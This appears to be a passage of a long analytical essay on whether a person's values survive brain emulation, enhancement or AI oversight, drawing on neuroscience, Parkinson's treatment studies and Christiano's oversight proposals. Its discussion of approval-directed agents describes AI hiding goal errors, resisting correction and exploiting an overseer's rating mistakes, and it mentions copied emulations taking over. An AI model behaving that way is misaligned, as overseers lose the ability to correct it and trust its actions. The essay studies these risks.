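Linssen and Koene define *fidelity* as the degree to which an emulation matches the person it came from. They propose testing both the network and the person. Network tests compare, for instance, how often neurons fire, how closely they fire together and how they respond to a stimulus. Tests of the person cover memory, attention, language, planning, motor skills and social understanding, along with personal memories and professional knowledge. Matching the original matters more than scoring high, so if the original had dyslexia, her emulation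 should have it too.

Most of these tests measure abilities, and only a few concern what a person cares about. Engineers could add questions about choices and compare the answers without a theory of preference. Suppose the researcher answers 200 such questions before the scan and, a month later, gives the same answer to 180 of them. The emulation should then agree with her first answers about 180 times, typically give or take about four by chance. Agreement on 176 would be no cause for concern, but agreement on 150 would be strong evidence of a change.

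Her inconsistency also limits what the test can detect. Suppose the copy would reliably make the opposite choice in one situation in a thousand. This would raise the rate of disagreement from 10% to roughly 10.1%, and engineers would need hundreds of thousands of questions to distinguish that from chance, more than the researcher could ever answer. Even if she could answer them all, the result would apply only to situations like those in the questions. High confidence in a copy therefore has to come partly from understanding how the scan and the model work.

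Emulations have one great advantage as experimental subjects. Engineers can save an emulation's state, ask it a question, then restore the state and ask again, and it will have no memory of the first attempt. *Whole Brain Emulation and the Evolution of Superorganisms* (Shulman 2010) describes using saved copies for exhaustive psychological tests and staged situations while observers watch the software directly. Such tests could show in great detail what the copy is like, but not whether it matches the researcher, because nobody can return a biological brain to an earlier state and the only answers available from her would be those she gave before the scan.

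Restarting is more useful for checking the computer model against itself. A model advances time in small steps, and Linssen and Koene warn that steps that are too long can make neurons fire together when they should not. Engineers could run the same saved state with steps half as long and see whether the responses changed. If not, the original steps were probably short enough for those responses. The method cannot expose anything that both versions leave out, such as an unmodelled chemical. Using it freely might also be wrong if every run is a person created for a test and then deleted.

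Linssen and Koene call even a comprehensive set of tests "a necessary, but not sufficient criterion". There is no standard set, and nobody has established what scores would be good enough. Zanichelli and colleagues likewise find that the field lacks agreed criteria. They recommend checking not only whether an emulation predicts neural activity, but also how it behaves in a body and how it responds when experimenters disturb parts of it. This last check helps because several models may fit the same passive recordings, and switching a neuron off can show which model represents the causes correctly.

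Choosing a tolerance brings back some of the original difficulty. Suppose two emulations of the researcher each differ from her on 2% of questions. One has different tastes in films, and the other no longer minds breaking promises to dying patients. Engineers must judge which differences matter to prefer the first. They can avoid most of that judgement by demanding a very close match on everything, but this makes the emulation more expensive. Linssen and Koene expect companies to sell versions of different quality, and a buyer who could not afford the best would have to decide which parts of herself to risk. She could probably do so sensibly without a formal theory, but she could no longer rely on the argument that exact copying keeps everything.

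### How far emulation has got

Nobody is close to running such tests on a human. Zanichelli and colleagues estimate that fewer than 500 people worldwide work directly on brain emulation. No method can yet record the individual signals of more than 90% of any animal's neurons at once. Mapping the connections between neurons has advanced faster. Researchers have complete connectomes of a nematode worm and several adult fruit flies, and the cost of reconstructing a neuron has fallen from an estimated $16,500 for the worm to about $100 in recent work on young zebrafish. But scientists rarely have both a connectome and activity recordings from the same animal, and they cannot yet reliably infer what a neuron does from its connections.

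The worm has only about 300 neurons, and scientists published its wiring in 1986. According to *Will whole brain emulation matter for the AI transition?*, the most advanced model of a whole worm reproduces basic movements but cannot learn and does not represent any particular worm.

Fly models have had more striking successes. *Sensorimotor behavior from an untrained brain-and-nerve-cord connectome* (2026) describes an earlier model that took its connection strengths from the wiring of a fly's brain and predicted which neurons control feeding and grooming. Experiments confirmed most of the predictions. The paper extends that model to 172,433 neurons in the brain and nerve cord, keeping the earlier model's published settings. Nobody trained the larger model to behave like a fly, so any realistic behaviour it produces is evidence about what the wiring can explain.

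Training an emulation makes its success harder to interpret. *Whole-Brain Connectomic Graph Model Enables Whole-Body Locomotion Control in Fruit Fly* (2026) uses a fly connectome as the structure of a program that controls a simulated body. If such a program learns to walk, the wiring can be used for walking, but training may have supplied something that the fly's own brain does differently. The body matters too. *The cyborg fly* (2026) concludes that reflexes survive when artificial parts that produce movement replace the natural ones, but coordination needs stand-ins.

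None of this work shows that a copy can keep an individual's preferences. It mainly targets behaviours that flies or worms share, such as walking and grooming. A more relevant experiment would record how one fly's habits differed from other flies', scan that fly, and test whether the resulting model had the same habits. Success would support the exact-copy argument in a very simple animal, and the experimenters would not need to define what a fly wants.

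Emulations of larger brains are a long way off. Schons's *Building Brains on a Computer* cites a 2023 Wellcome Trust estimate that imaging a mouse's 70 million neurons would cost $200 million to $300 million, and that having people correct the resulting map would cost another $7 billion to $21 billion. Automation may greatly reduce the correction cost. The Allen Institute's *How far are we from a human brain simulation* suggests that a human emulation is probably a few decades away.

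### Emulation as a route to safe AI

In *Whole Brain Emulation, as a platform for creating safe AGI*, a talk on joint work with Shulman, Salamon says she thinks emulation would probably improve the chance of developing artificial general intelligence safely. Emulated people would be relatively well understood, so governments and companies could prepare for them. If a country led its rivals by four years and ran its emulations a thousand times faster than humans, the emulations would have four thousand subjective years to work on safety. Faster hardware would also speed up the emulations, so it would not by itself let the AI programs they studied outpace them.

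Salamon warns that a world of emulations would not be stable. Emulated researchers could speed up the building of powerful AI, as the critics in 2010 also pointed out. People could also alter emulations, select the most productive versions and copy them immediately, and a single group of copies might take over. She thinks such a world would eventually end in totalitarianism, extinction, or an intelligence explosion (a rapid series of self-improvements by AI) that people might or might not control. On this view, emulation is useful only if it makes the good outcome more likely than developing AI directly would, and neither route guarantees that outcome. Even a faithful copy would keep a person's bad values, which Salamon illustrated with a picture of marching soldiers.

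The assumption that emulations would run very fast now looks doubtful for early ones. *Will whole brain emulation matter for the AI transition?*, which its author wrote with help from an AI system, roughly estimates that one emulation would need 10,000 to 40,000 advanced chips, cost about $40,000 an hour and run at most about five times as fast as a human. At that speed, a four-year lead would give about twenty years of work rather than four thousand. The author also expects general AI to arrive first. In that case, emulations could help with the transition only if governments held back further AI development while engineers built the emulations.

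Eckersley and Sandberg (2014), in *Is Brain Emulation Dangerous?*, conclude that emulation would probably be safer if it came early, because slower computers would make its effects more gradual. They also suggest, less confidently, that scanning brains before scientists fully understand them may be safer, because more people would then be among the first emulations. Much depends on computer security. Emulation is more likely to destabilise international politics if thieves can easily steal computing time. If computers are secure, publishing the technology openly appears safer than keeping it secret. Security also matters for preserving values, because someone who stole a perfectly faithful copy of the researcher could alter it or force it to work for purposes she would hate.

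Shulman's paper on superorganisms describes how people might keep the values of copied emulations stable without knowing what those values are. A *superorganism*, in his sense, is a group of related emulations whose members will sacrifice themselves for shared aims. Its members could agree to work for a short time, then be deleted and replaced with fresh copies from the same saved state. New experiences would have no time to change their values, and each restart would restore whatever preference the saved state contained.

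Restarting an emulation from a saved copy protects only the values it had when it was saved. An employer might save the researcher in her most productive hour, when she was least inclined to think about her children. Constant restarts would also stop her from growing wiser, if she wanted to. Emulations willing to accept deletion might not be typical of humanity, although Shulman notes that people's views on survival vary. In a survey of philosophers, more than a third accepted or leaned towards the view that a person survives if a machine destroys her body and builds an identical one elsewhere, and slightly fewer thought that she dies.

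Shulman expects superorganisms to do well in competition because they can replace tired workers with fresh copies and delete failed experiments. They could also staff a police force or bureaucracy with officials who never drift from their original aims, whether those are to enforce a liberal constitution or a permanent dictatorship. Two rival powers could use joint teams of copies to monitor a treaty, restarting them regularly so that they carried no secrets home. Shulman thinks a global authority of this kind might be necessary to control competition between emulations. Without one, a small gain in productivity could decide which groups survived, and emulations might have to accept software changes that made them better workers but risked insanity or a change of values.

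## Judging whether an enhancement keeps a person's values

Engineers can test an emulation of the medical researcher by checking whether it behaves as she does, and a large difference counts against it. This test is little help to doctors who enhance her, because they want her behavior to change. They have to decide which changes come from pursuing the same ends better and which come from pursuing new ones.

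A contributor to a discussion on the Oxford blog Practical Ethics noticed that people who think of a mind as a pattern, and so don't object to copying it into a computer, are usually happy for someone to improve the copy too, although improving a pattern changes it and copying does not. Turner and Schneider (2020), in *Could You Merge With AI*, consider the view that a person survives by inheriting her own memories, beliefs and personality. On that view, a radical enhancement could interrupt this inheritance, and the person would no longer exist. They are concerned with survival, which is a separate matter from values. The researcher might keep every memory and stop caring about sick children, or forget most of her childhood and still want the cure.

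The doctors can begin by separating what she believes from what she wants. Suppose that before the treatment she chose project *A* because she gave it a 40% chance of producing the cure and gave project *B* 10%. Afterwards she switches to *B*. If she now puts the chances at 20% and 60%, and can show her colleagues why, then anyone who still wanted the cure would switch too. The doctors can also test her values before and after the treatment by offering her choices with chances they set themselves, such as a drug for certain or a 45% chance of the cure. If her answers change, her beliefs about the chances cannot be the reason, so her values may have changed. But she may also have misjudged the gamble the first time, and a treatment that improves her thinking should correct such mistakes. The method also covers only outcomes that she could understand before the treatment.

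### Changed wants in Parkinson's patients

Doctors already detect changes in what Parkinson's patients want, and they do it without a mathematical account of preference. Parkinson's disease destroys brain cells that make dopamine, a chemical involved in both movement and motivation. Drugs called dopamine agonists imitate dopamine and make it easier to move, but some patients who take them begin to gamble, shop, eat or seek sex compulsively. Doctors call these problems *impulse control disorders*.

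The best-known study of these disorders is DOMINION, which Daniel Weintraub and colleagues published in 2010. According to NEJM Clinician's *More data on dopamine agonist–associated impulse control disorders*, the researchers randomly selected 3,090 patients during clinic visits in the United States and Canada and interviewed them about the four behaviours. A drug manufacturer supported the work. MDedge, reporting on an earlier conference poster, says that 17% of patients on agonists had a current disorder, against 7% of the others. All four disorders were more common in patients on agonists, with the widest relative gap for binge eating (5.6% against 1.7%) and the narrowest for gambling (3.5% against 1.6%).

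If the drugs caused the whole gap, they caused the disorder in about 10 of every 17 affected patients on agonists, and the other 7 would have had one anyway. We can't tell from the figures which patients belong to which group. The gap may also have other causes, because DOMINION measured each patient only once and doctors decided who took agonists, without random assignment. Doctors often prefer agonists for younger patients, and *Risk factors for impulse control disorders and related behaviors in Parkinson's disease* lists youth as a risk factor. Later work makes a causal role more likely. In Spain, *Non-motor symptom burden in patients with Parkinson's disease with impulse control disorders* found that the risk rose with the dose. *Contributing Factors and Evolution of Impulse Control Disorder* (Binck, Pauly and colleagues, 2020) found disorders in 15.4% of Luxembourg patients on agonists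 and 6.9% of those not on them, and the rate among agonist users rose over the next two years.

Doctors recognise these changes by ordinary signs. A man who never gambled may empty his savings a year or two after starting the drug. He may be horrified by what he is doing, or his wife may report it because he has hidden it. When the doctor lowers the dose or stops the drug, the behaviour often fades. *The Parkinson’s Real-World Impact Assessment (PRISM) Study*, a European survey, fits this pattern, since most of these behaviours were more common in current users than in people who had stopped. But the survey did not follow anyone through the change. Kon, Ueno and colleagues (2018), in *The factors associated with impulse control behaviors in Parkinson's disease*, found only four earlier reports on how often patients recover.

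These signs would be less useful for the medical researcher. The gambler's distress is good evidence because it suggests that he still wants what he wanted before, but she feels no distress. If her interest in mathematics faded when the treatment stopped, the doctors would know that the treatment had sustained it, but not that gaining it had been a loss. A depressed patient who regains interest in her children while taking a drug may lose it again when she stops, and nobody concludes that the interest was not really hers. Comparison with the past can be ambiguous too. Affected patients in the Spanish study were more likely to have had an impulsive personality or another disorder before they fell ill, so for some of them the drug may have weakened a restraint without creating a new desire.

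The nearest parallel to her case is hobbyism, the PRISM survey's term for excessive absorption in a hobby. It affected 14.7% of patients, whereas gambling affected 4.2%. A retired accountant who starts painting for ten hours a day may be ill, or he may have discovered what he likes. His doctor will probably ask whether he still eats, sleeps and talks to his family. Those questions are about harm and control, and his answers could all be reassuring even if his exact preference had changed.

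Without an agreed definition, researchers also report very different rates. The Spanish team found disorders in 12.7% of 613 patients (and 1.6% of 179 people without the disease). *Prevalence and clinical characteristics of impulse control disorder* found symptoms in 42 of 90 Brazilian patients, or 47%. The studies differed in their patients, drugs and questionnaires, and in when they counted a habit as a symptom. Yet in all these studies, patients on agonists were worse affected than the rest. So doctors can notice gross loss and rank treatments by risk, even though their estimates of how many patients have changed differ by a factor of more than three.

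### Personality after deep brain stimulation

Surgeons can also treat Parkinson's disease by implanting electrodes that send pulses into the brain. Doctors can switch the pulses off, so they can consult the same patient in both states. Albert Leentjens and colleagues reported a case in 2004 in which stimulation allowed a Dutch patient to move but made him manic. Medication did not help, and he ran up serious debts. With the stimulator off he could think clearly but was confined to bed. His doctors asked him to choose while it was off, and he chose to have it on and live in a psychiatric hospital.

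The doctors let the unstimulated man decide because he could understand and weigh the options. They had to judge his competence, which doctors do regularly, but they did not need to know his exact preference. Applying the same rule to an enhancement would be awkward, because the treated researcher is more competent than before by any ordinary test and so would become the judge of her own treatment.

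Researchers disagree about how often deep brain stimulation changes personality. Schüpbach and colleagues (2006), in *Neurosurgery in Parkinson Disease*, interviewed 29 patients before and after surgery, and 19 described feeling strange or unfamiliar to themselves afterwards. Gilbert, Viaña and Ineichen (2018), in *Deflating the "DBS Causes Personality Changes" Bubble*, searched more than 1,500 articles and found very little first-hand evidence that stimulation changes personality, though ethicists often repeat the claim. Other factors could also explain what patients report. The disease itself affects mood and motivation. Patients usually take less medication after the operation, which can leave them apathetic. Someone who recovers after ten years of illness may also have to rebuild a marriage that had come to depend on one partner nursing the other.

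Extreme cases are easier to judge. *Aligning Superintelligent Humans*, an essay on enhancing people with brain implants, describes a woman whose electrode produced erotic feelings and who pressed its button so often that she neglected all her obligations. People could tell without a theory or a control group that something had gone wrong.

### Intelligence, patience and risk

These treatments affect motivation as a side effect. A treatment aimed purely at intelligence might too, if how well people think affects what they want. In *Are Risk Aversion and Impatience Related to Cognitive Ability?*, Dohmen, Falk and colleagues (2010) tested about a thousand adults from a random sample of the German population. Participants matched symbols to digits against the clock and named as many animals as they could. They also chose between a sure payment and a gamble, and between money now and more money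 in a year, knowing that some would receive what they chose. Those who scored higher on the tests were more willing to take the gamble and to wait.

The result for patience has held up better than the one for risk. Shamosh and Gray (2008) found a correlation of −0.23 between intelligence and preferring a smaller reward sooner across 24 studies. In 97 studies of gambles where people could only gain, covering more than 90,000 participants, Lilleholt (2019) found that more able people were slightly more willing to take risks. He found no relation in gambles with possible losses.

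Even a firm correlation would not show what an enhancement does. People who grew up in secure homes may have learned both to do well in tests and to trust that a promised payment will arrive, and a drug could raise someone's test score without giving her that trust. Some of the correlation may also come from mistakes. Suppose a list offers ten choices between a safe payment and a gamble, and a woman really prefers the safe payment in three of them. If she answers two of the ten at random, she will take the safe payment 3.4 times on average, so she will look more cautious than she is. On a list where she really prefers the safe payment seven times, two random answers will lower the average to 6.6, and she will look bolder than she is. Andersson, Holm and colleagues (2016), in *Risk Aversion Relates to Cognitive Ability: Preferences or Noise?*, gave Danish participants lists of both kinds.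 More able people appeared less averse to risk on the first kind and more averse on the second.

If the treated researcher begins to accept more gambles, she may have acquired a taste for risk, or she may have stopped making mistakes. So even a short questionnaire about money raises Armstrong and Mindermann's problem of distinguishing a person's reward function from her planner.

### A controlled trial

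Doctors could use a randomised trial to separate the treatment's effects from those of upbringing, illness and ordinary ageing. They would ask, say, 400 volunteers what they care about and observe some of their choices, treat a random half, and measure everyone again a year later. If untreated volunteers changed 10% of their answers and treated volunteers changed 18%, the treatment would have caused the extra 8 percentage points, apart from chance. The doctors could add a third, untreated group with expert advisers to explain the facts and check their reasoning. If the advised volunteers changed their answers in the same direction as the treated ones, the treatment probably improved people's understanding without changing their ends. This comparison works only for reasons that an adviser can explain to an unenhanced person.

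No simpler method gives better evidence, but a trial of this size would miss many changes. With 200 people in each group, it has about a four in five chance of detecting an average shift of 0.28 standard deviations in a trait such as generosity (a standard deviation is the usual measure of how much people vary). To have the same chance of detecting a shift a tenth as large, it would need a hundred times as many people. Changes in opposite directions can also cancel out in the average. If half the treated volunteers became more generous and half less, the average might not move, though the spread would widen.

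Rare failures are even harder to detect. If the treatment ruined the values of one patient in a thousand, there would be an 82% chance that none of the 200 treated volunteers was affected. The doctors would need to treat about 3,000 people without a failure to be 95% confident that the true rate was below one in a thousand, and they would have to be able to recognise any failure that occurred.

Dopamine agonists illustrate the problem of slow change. *Risk factors for impulse control disorders* cites a small study in which 39% of patients who had no such disorder at the start developed one. Half of those cases began 23 months or more after the patient started the drug, so a one-year trial would have missed most of them. Trials can also miss a change because nobody measures it. American regulators approved two of the main agonists, pramipexole and ropinirole, in 1997, after trials that concentrated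 on movement. Most of the reports linking them to gambling appeared several years later, when doctors noticed the behavior in their patients.

A longer trial with more questions would help, but it could not put people in situations that do not yet exist. The doctors can ask a volunteer how she would treat people far less intelligent than herself if she governed them, but her answer is only a prediction. During the trial, she lives among unenhanced colleagues who can argue with her, fire her or call the police. Those restraints might weaken if much of the population had the treatment, and then the behaviour of 200 volunteers in an unenhanced society would be a poor guide to how enhanced people would act.

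### The reversal test

Since evidence of this kind is scarce, some philosophers have proposed general rules for judging enhancements. Bostrom and Ord (2006), in *The Reversal Test*, noticed that people often object to changing something, such as average intelligence, in either direction. Someone who thinks raising average intelligence would have bad consequences should consider whether lowering it would have good ones. If she thinks that would be bad too, she believes the present level happens to be about the best possible, and she should explain why. If she can't, she may be biased in favour of the way things are.

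Tsvi Benson-Tilsen (tsvibt), who works on human intelligence amplification, applies the test to the danger from AI in *HIA and X-risk part 1* (2025). He argues that making people less intelligent would not reduce the danger and that the present level of intelligence is unlikely to be the best one, so making people more intelligent would probably reduce the danger. He adds that this is not really a proof. One gap is that the best level might be only slightly higher than the present one. If the danger fell as average IQ rose by 10 points and grew after that, both premises would be true, but a rise of 50 points could still be worse than none.

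Benson-Tilsen gives the kind of explanation that Bostrom and Ord ask for in *HIA and X-risk part 2* (2026), which collects arguments against his own position. Laws, schools and customs have adapted to people as they are, and a rapid change in ability could disrupt whatever capacity society has to control dangerous technology. The present level of ability might therefore be best for now.

The test is weaker when the question is whether an enhancement preserves values, because the present is then special for an obvious reason. The doctors are measuring distance from the researcher's present values, which is zero before treatment and cannot go lower. Someone who believes that making her either cleverer or duller might change her values need not be biased.

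Bostrom and Ord also tell a story in which a chemical in the water threatens to lower everyone's intelligence, and people take a gene therapy that exactly offsets it. When the chemical later disappears, everyone is cleverer than before. Hardly anyone would want to undo the therapy, so it seems inconsistent to reject the same increase today. But the story leads readers to assume that the therapy changed nothing else important, and the doctors want to know whether a real therapy would change values. The test is still useful against selective worry. Someone who refuses a mild enhancement because it might alter her values should explain why she worries less about what ageing, poor sleep or a demanding job does to them.

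### The evolutionary heuristic

In *The Wisdom of Nature*, Bostrom and Sandberg (2009) propose a different rule. They ask why, if a change to the human body would be an improvement, people have not already evolved that way. They accept three kinds of answer. First, conditions may have changed. A brain that uses more energy was a danger when food was short, but need not be one now. Second, the change may promote something people value that did not help their ancestors reproduce. Third, evolution may have been unable to produce the change, because no series of small useful steps led to it or there was too little time. If none of these answers fits, the enhancement probably has a hidden drawback.

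Benson-Tilsen's *Overview of strong human intelligence amplification methods* (2024) calls the same obstacle Algernon's law and lists similar ways around it. For example, brains evolved without access to metal, radio or a reliable supply of good food, and people may accept having fewer descendants in return for greater intelligence.

Giving the second of Bostrom and Sandberg's answers requires only a rough idea of what people value. The heuristic's more serious limitation is that it is about reproduction. Natural selection kept the motives that helped people's ancestors survive and have children, but it never acted on anyone far cleverer than those ancestors, so it can't show whether such a person would still care about strangers. The third answer makes this limitation worse. If evolution could not have produced a particular brain implant, its absence in humans is no evidence against it,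 but there is also no history of people living with anything like it.

The heuristic does give a further reason to rank changes within the natural human range above changes beyond it, because natural selection has already tested brains within that range. Benson-Tilsen's aim is already outside it. He wants to create many people seven standard deviations above average in ability. He estimates that about one person in 10¹² reaches that level, and fewer than 10¹² people have ever lived. He advises against going further because he thinks the extra risk is unnecessary.

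### Amplifying intelligence as a response to AI

Benson-Tilsen wants such people because he thinks nobody alive knows how to make very capable AI safe. He says Yudkowsky also regards amplification as a main way out, provided that the world first delays the development of such AI. Yudkowsky's essay on the fragility of value may give reason to doubt that enhancement is safe, but someone can have that doubt and still prefer enhancement to building an AI from scratch.

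Benson-Tilsen also answers the objection that the world needs better values rather than more cleverness. He says that judgement and wisdom are difficult mental tasks and that even values depend on understanding, so intelligence should help with all of them. He suspects that cleverer AI researchers would be quicker to see the danger in their own work, though he admits that very clever people can deceive themselves.

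He then lists arguments for the opposite case, though he thinks many of them are wrong or misleadingly put. One is that developers can increase only what they can measure, which in practice means IQ, so the result may be people who are more capable but no wiser. He compares them to a three-year-old who suddenly gains an adult's strength. The child would do little harm if he also gained an adult's self-control, but the result would be disastrous if he didn't. Another argument is that society might find it harder to teach values to people so unlike anyone before them, to understand what they were doing, or to notice when they were lying. Those who chose enhancement might already be unusually reckless. An early group might form a close community and share the same errors, which would undermine the hope that a varied population would correct its members. Even the values of people without the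 treatment might drift if they came to feel that they had no say in the future and stopped caring about it.

A reader of the second part argued that intelligence must do little to improve strategic judgement, because millions of people are cleverer than he is and almost none of them work on the danger from AI. This is weak evidence, since those people may have judged the danger differently or may care more about other things, and their behaviour alone is not enough to tell which.

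Critics in another exchange objected that nobody knows how to increase intelligence in humans or machines while keeping preferences the same. One added that anyone who assumes it can be done in humans has assumed away much of what makes AI hard to align. Supporters reply that the human case is different because an enhanced human starts with a human brain and body, a childhood and the usual capacity for empathy, and because the size of the skull limits how far one person can go. They add that developers could increase the dose gradually and watch what happens. For similar reasons, Benson-Tilsen rates value drift as a greater danger for emulation than for the biological methods, though he says the numbers in his comparison are made up. These are sensible reasons to prefer one route to another, but they do not show that drift would be small on any of them.

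His preferred method is to choose or edit the genes of embryos, which leaves no earlier person whose values the intervention could preserve. The question can only be how the child's values compare with those of the child who would otherwise have been born, or with those of the parents and their society. A trial would also take about twenty years, because the children would have to grow up.

Because the proposed change is so large, even weak correlations with other traits matter. The overview argues that because existing genetic scores explain more than 12% of the variation in IQ, selecting for a score ten standard deviations above average would add about 50 IQ points. Suppose the same score had a correlation of only 0.05 with willingness to take risks. If the relation stayed linear that far out, the average child selected this way would be half a standard deviation above today's average,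 and so more willing to take risks than about 69% of people today. Researchers could measure such correlations in advance and try to select against unwanted changes, but only in traits they had thought to measure.

*Aligning Superintelligent Humans* is more optimistic. It argues that people can observe their own minds far better than a company can inspect an AI, so an enhancement that improved introspection along with intelligence would make values more stable. It offers no experimental evidence for this, and it uses "value stability" to mean a readiness to use great power to secure a long period of reflection for humanity, which is not the same as keeping one's own earlier values. It proposes choosing people with long records of helping others and enhancing them in groups. In the discussion that followed, one participant doubted that any formula exists for becoming more capable safely. They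 thought people would have to keep working it out as they went, perhaps with an unmodified earlier version of each mind to check the new one. Another was about 95% confident that there is a sound mathematical theory of how a mind can trust its more capable successors, but gave people only about a 10% chance of finding it before someone builds a superhuman AI or enhances a human that far.

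## Letting an overseer's judgement stand in for a theory

Enhancement and emulation change a person, so someone has to ask whether her values survived. With oversight, a machine follows her judgement and she can stay as she is. Suppose an AI runs the medical researcher's laboratory and has to choose among thousands of possible experiments. Its developers have no definition of her preferences, but they can instruct it to do whatever she would approve of after enough thought. People often give each other instructions like this. For example, a man making his will can ask his sister to share out his books fairly without defining fairness.

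Unlike the sister, who will actually make her decision, the researcher will never think at length about every experiment. The AI has to predict what the researcher would say if she did, so someone must specify how long she would think, under what conditions and with whose help. Paul Christiano, an AI safety researcher, has proposed several ways to specify this since 2012. They differ mainly in how far the imagined thinking departs from what a person could actually do.

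### A goal defined by a long deliberation

*Indirect normativity* is Nick Bostrom's term for describing what is good by describing how to find out. *A formalization of indirect normativity* (Christiano, 2012) turned this idea into a precise goal for an AI. Christiano claimed only that the goal was "not terrible", meaning that an AI pursuing it without restriction would not obviously cause a disaster. He did not think it solved the problem of controlling AI.

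1. Researchers record how a person's brain responds to what she sees and hears. They define *H* as the simplest model that reproduces the recordings.
2. They describe mathematically an imaginary setting in which *H* has a computer of unlimited power. She can use it to create a pleasant place to work, consult copies of herself or other people, and think for as long as she needs.
3. When *H* has finished, she outputs a number. The AI's goal is to make that number as high as possible.

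The number can depend on what the AI does, because *H* can use her computer to simulate the outside world with the AI in it. She might, for example, output a high number only if the AI replaces itself with a better design.

Nobody has to carry out the deliberation. *Thoughts on the Value-Loading Problem*, an essay on how to give an AI goals, describes a version in which *H* produces a utility function. It compares this to defining *n* as the number of primes below 2^(2^100), which is an exact definition even though computing *n* is hopeless. An AI could still reach conclusions about *H*'s output, just as a mathematician can estimate *n*. For instance, it could be nearly certain that *H*'s utility function would give a low number to a world full of torture.

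A participant in *formalizing value extrapolation*, an online discussion of the proposal, questioned where that certainty would come from. Suppose the definition contained only a cryptographic hash of the brain recordings, a short code that identifies them and that nobody can feasibly reverse. It would still pick out the same *H* and goal, but an AI could not learn from the formula that *H* dislikes torture. The AI would have to observe real people and work out that *H* is a model of one of them. Christiano hoped that an AI as capable as humans would do this, since humans can.

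Preference enters this construction through the brain recordings and the choice of setting. The result is a formal theory of preference in the sense that it defines a procedure, but Christiano avoids assuming that her preference has any particular structure. For example, to find out what a divided committee wants, he would predict what its members would agree on after more discussion. Inferring a utility function from their votes would require assuming that the votes already expressed a sensible compromise.

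The procedure outputs a utility function, so it could in principle serve as the doctor's map *P*, but only if the deliberation itself preserved the researcher's values. There are several reasons to doubt that it would.

One problem is error in the model. *Thoughts on the Value-Loading Problem* cites the statistician George Box's warning that all models are wrong, and applies it to *H*. Suppose that, on average, the model makes one decision every 10,000 simulated days that the real person would not have made. Its chance of getting through a simulated century without such a decision is about 3%. Christiano has replied that a slightly wrong model would still produce good results if its only job were to pass on an instruction such as "do what people want". Many different people would give that instruction, so it doesn't depend on every detail of one brain.

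A perfect model might change too. One commenter imagined kidnapping someone and telling him he would spend the rest of his life answering a simple moral question, such as whether to cure a man called Brad of cancer. After ten years he might be mentally ill, or give the wrong answer out of spite. Entertainment might distract him or alter his values. Christiano answered that *H* would have a far more comfortable life than the prisoner, but acknowledged that her values might change in other ways. For example, she would soon realise that she was in a hypothetical situation, and might start to care more about hypothetical people than real ones.

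Another commenter pointed out that small differences at the start could lead to very different results, because her early choices would shape her surroundings, which would shape her later choices. *H* would also have to organise a productive community of simulated people and keep their values from drifting, which is an example of the problem the deliberation is supposed to solve.

A more general objection applies to treating the output as a definition of human values. People can already describe from outside how the deliberation might go wrong. If the output were what they valued by definition, it could not be wrong, and these worries would make no sense. So people must be judging the procedure by some other standard, however vague. The procedure can still be useful, just as a thermometer can be useful to someone who knows it is sometimes wrong. But someone has to argue that the procedure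 tracks exact preference, and a precise definition does not supply that argument.

### Approving one action at a time

In 2014 Christiano proposed a much less demanding kind of judgement. For each available action *a*, an *approval-directed agent* estimates the rating *V*(*a*) that its overseer would give if she considered the action at length. It then takes the action with the highest expected rating, rather than aiming at a good future.

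The researcher needs to know only what the AI knows to rate an action, whereas to rate a whole future she might have to evaluate billions of years of history in worlds stranger to her than a modern city would be to the first farmers. Suppose the AI has to choose one of two boxes, one of which contains a diamond. She needs only to work out which box is more likely to contain it on the AI's evidence, not where it actually is. Christiano thinks a few hours at a desk under normal conditions might be enough for many decisions, and that her values would have little time to change in so short a period.

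The overseer still has to give ratings sensibly, because the AI will be uncertain about them. Suppose the AI is driving towards a bridge that it thinks has a 1% chance of collapsing, and it believes the overseer knows whether the bridge is safe. If she gives 1 to the best action and 0 to any other, crossing has an expected rating of 0.99 and a detour has 0.01, so the AI crosses. She could instead give 1 to a safe crossing, 0 to a fatal one and 0.999 to a detour. The AI would then take the detour, because 0.999 is higher than the expected rating of 0.99 for crossing. She could also mark the crossing down because it was reckless given the AI's evidence, even if she knew that the bridge was sound.

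This approach represents preference with an overseer's ratings of particular actions. A developer can train a model on real ratings without defining exact preference, but the AI would then follow something closer to ordinary preference. To make *V* precise, the developer would have to define "the overseer" and "considered at length", and those definitions would again form a theory of a procedure.

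Christiano's main argument for approval-direction is that its mistakes are milder than those of goal-directed AI. An AI with a slightly wrong goal has a reason to hide the error and resist correction. If the overseer of an approval-directed AI rates actions carelessly, the AI will probably do mediocre work, and she will notice. She can also approve of changes to the AI's design, which is part of why Christiano expects such an AI to be corrigible.

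The drawback is that the AI takes an action only if it looks good to both the AI and its overseer. In chess, it would play the move she thought was best, even if it could see a better one. Christiano therefore wants to improve the overseer and the AI together, with the AI helping her judge its proposals. If the AI instead searched a huge range of actions that she understood poorly, it might find one whose description would persuade her to approve it. He suggests that the parts of the AI that generate and examine proposals should also do only what she would approve of, so that they don't look for mistakes in her ratings to exploit. Nobody has shown how to reliably train a system to behave this way.

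### A person consulting copies of herself

An overseer can extend her judgement by asking for help. *Humans Consulting HCH* (Christiano, 2018) describes a person with a machine that answers each question exactly as she would if she had the machine. She can therefore consult a copy of herself, who can consult further copies, and so on. Christiano, who first published the idea in 2016, calls this process HCH, for "Humans Consulting HCH". He presented it as the best way he knew to specify a person's enlightened judgement precisely, but said it had plenty of problems.

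A finite version can be built up in layers. Let *A*₀(*Q*) be the researcher's own answer to question *Q*. Then

*A*ₙ₊₁(*Q*) = her answer to *Q* if she can put questions to *A*ₙ.

Suppose she has to decide whether to start a drug trial. She might ask her copies whether the animal results are sound, what could go wrong and which patients would benefit. The copy who gets the question about animal results might ask other copies to check one experiment each. If everyone asks ten questions and there are three layers below her, 1,111 versions of her, including the original, work on the decision. Each works for perhaps an hour, so nobody spends a century in isolation.

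The unlimited version is harder to define. One reader pointed out that HCH is a *fixed point*, something that a process leaves unchanged, and that the process may have many fixed points, including strange ones. For example, if the researcher always repeated the machine's answer, a machine that always answered "yes" and one that always answered "no" would both satisfy the definition. Building up from *A*₀ removes this ambiguity, but the answer may then depend on the number of layers.

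HCH is a formal theory of a procedure if someone supplies a precise model of the person. Her preferences enter through thousands of short judgements and her choice of which questions to ask. An important consideration could get lost because no copy sees the whole problem. Errors can also travel upwards. If each of the 1,111 copies has a one in a thousand chance of accepting a persuasive but wrong argument, the chance that at least one does so is about two in three. Copies who check each other's work will catch random slips, but they share blind spots.

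Christiano saw a tension between safety and usefulness. A person who is more guarded about what she asks and believes will make the system less capable, but its answers are more likely to reflect her interests. He did not know whether a prudent person could achieve both.

### Debate and sandwiching

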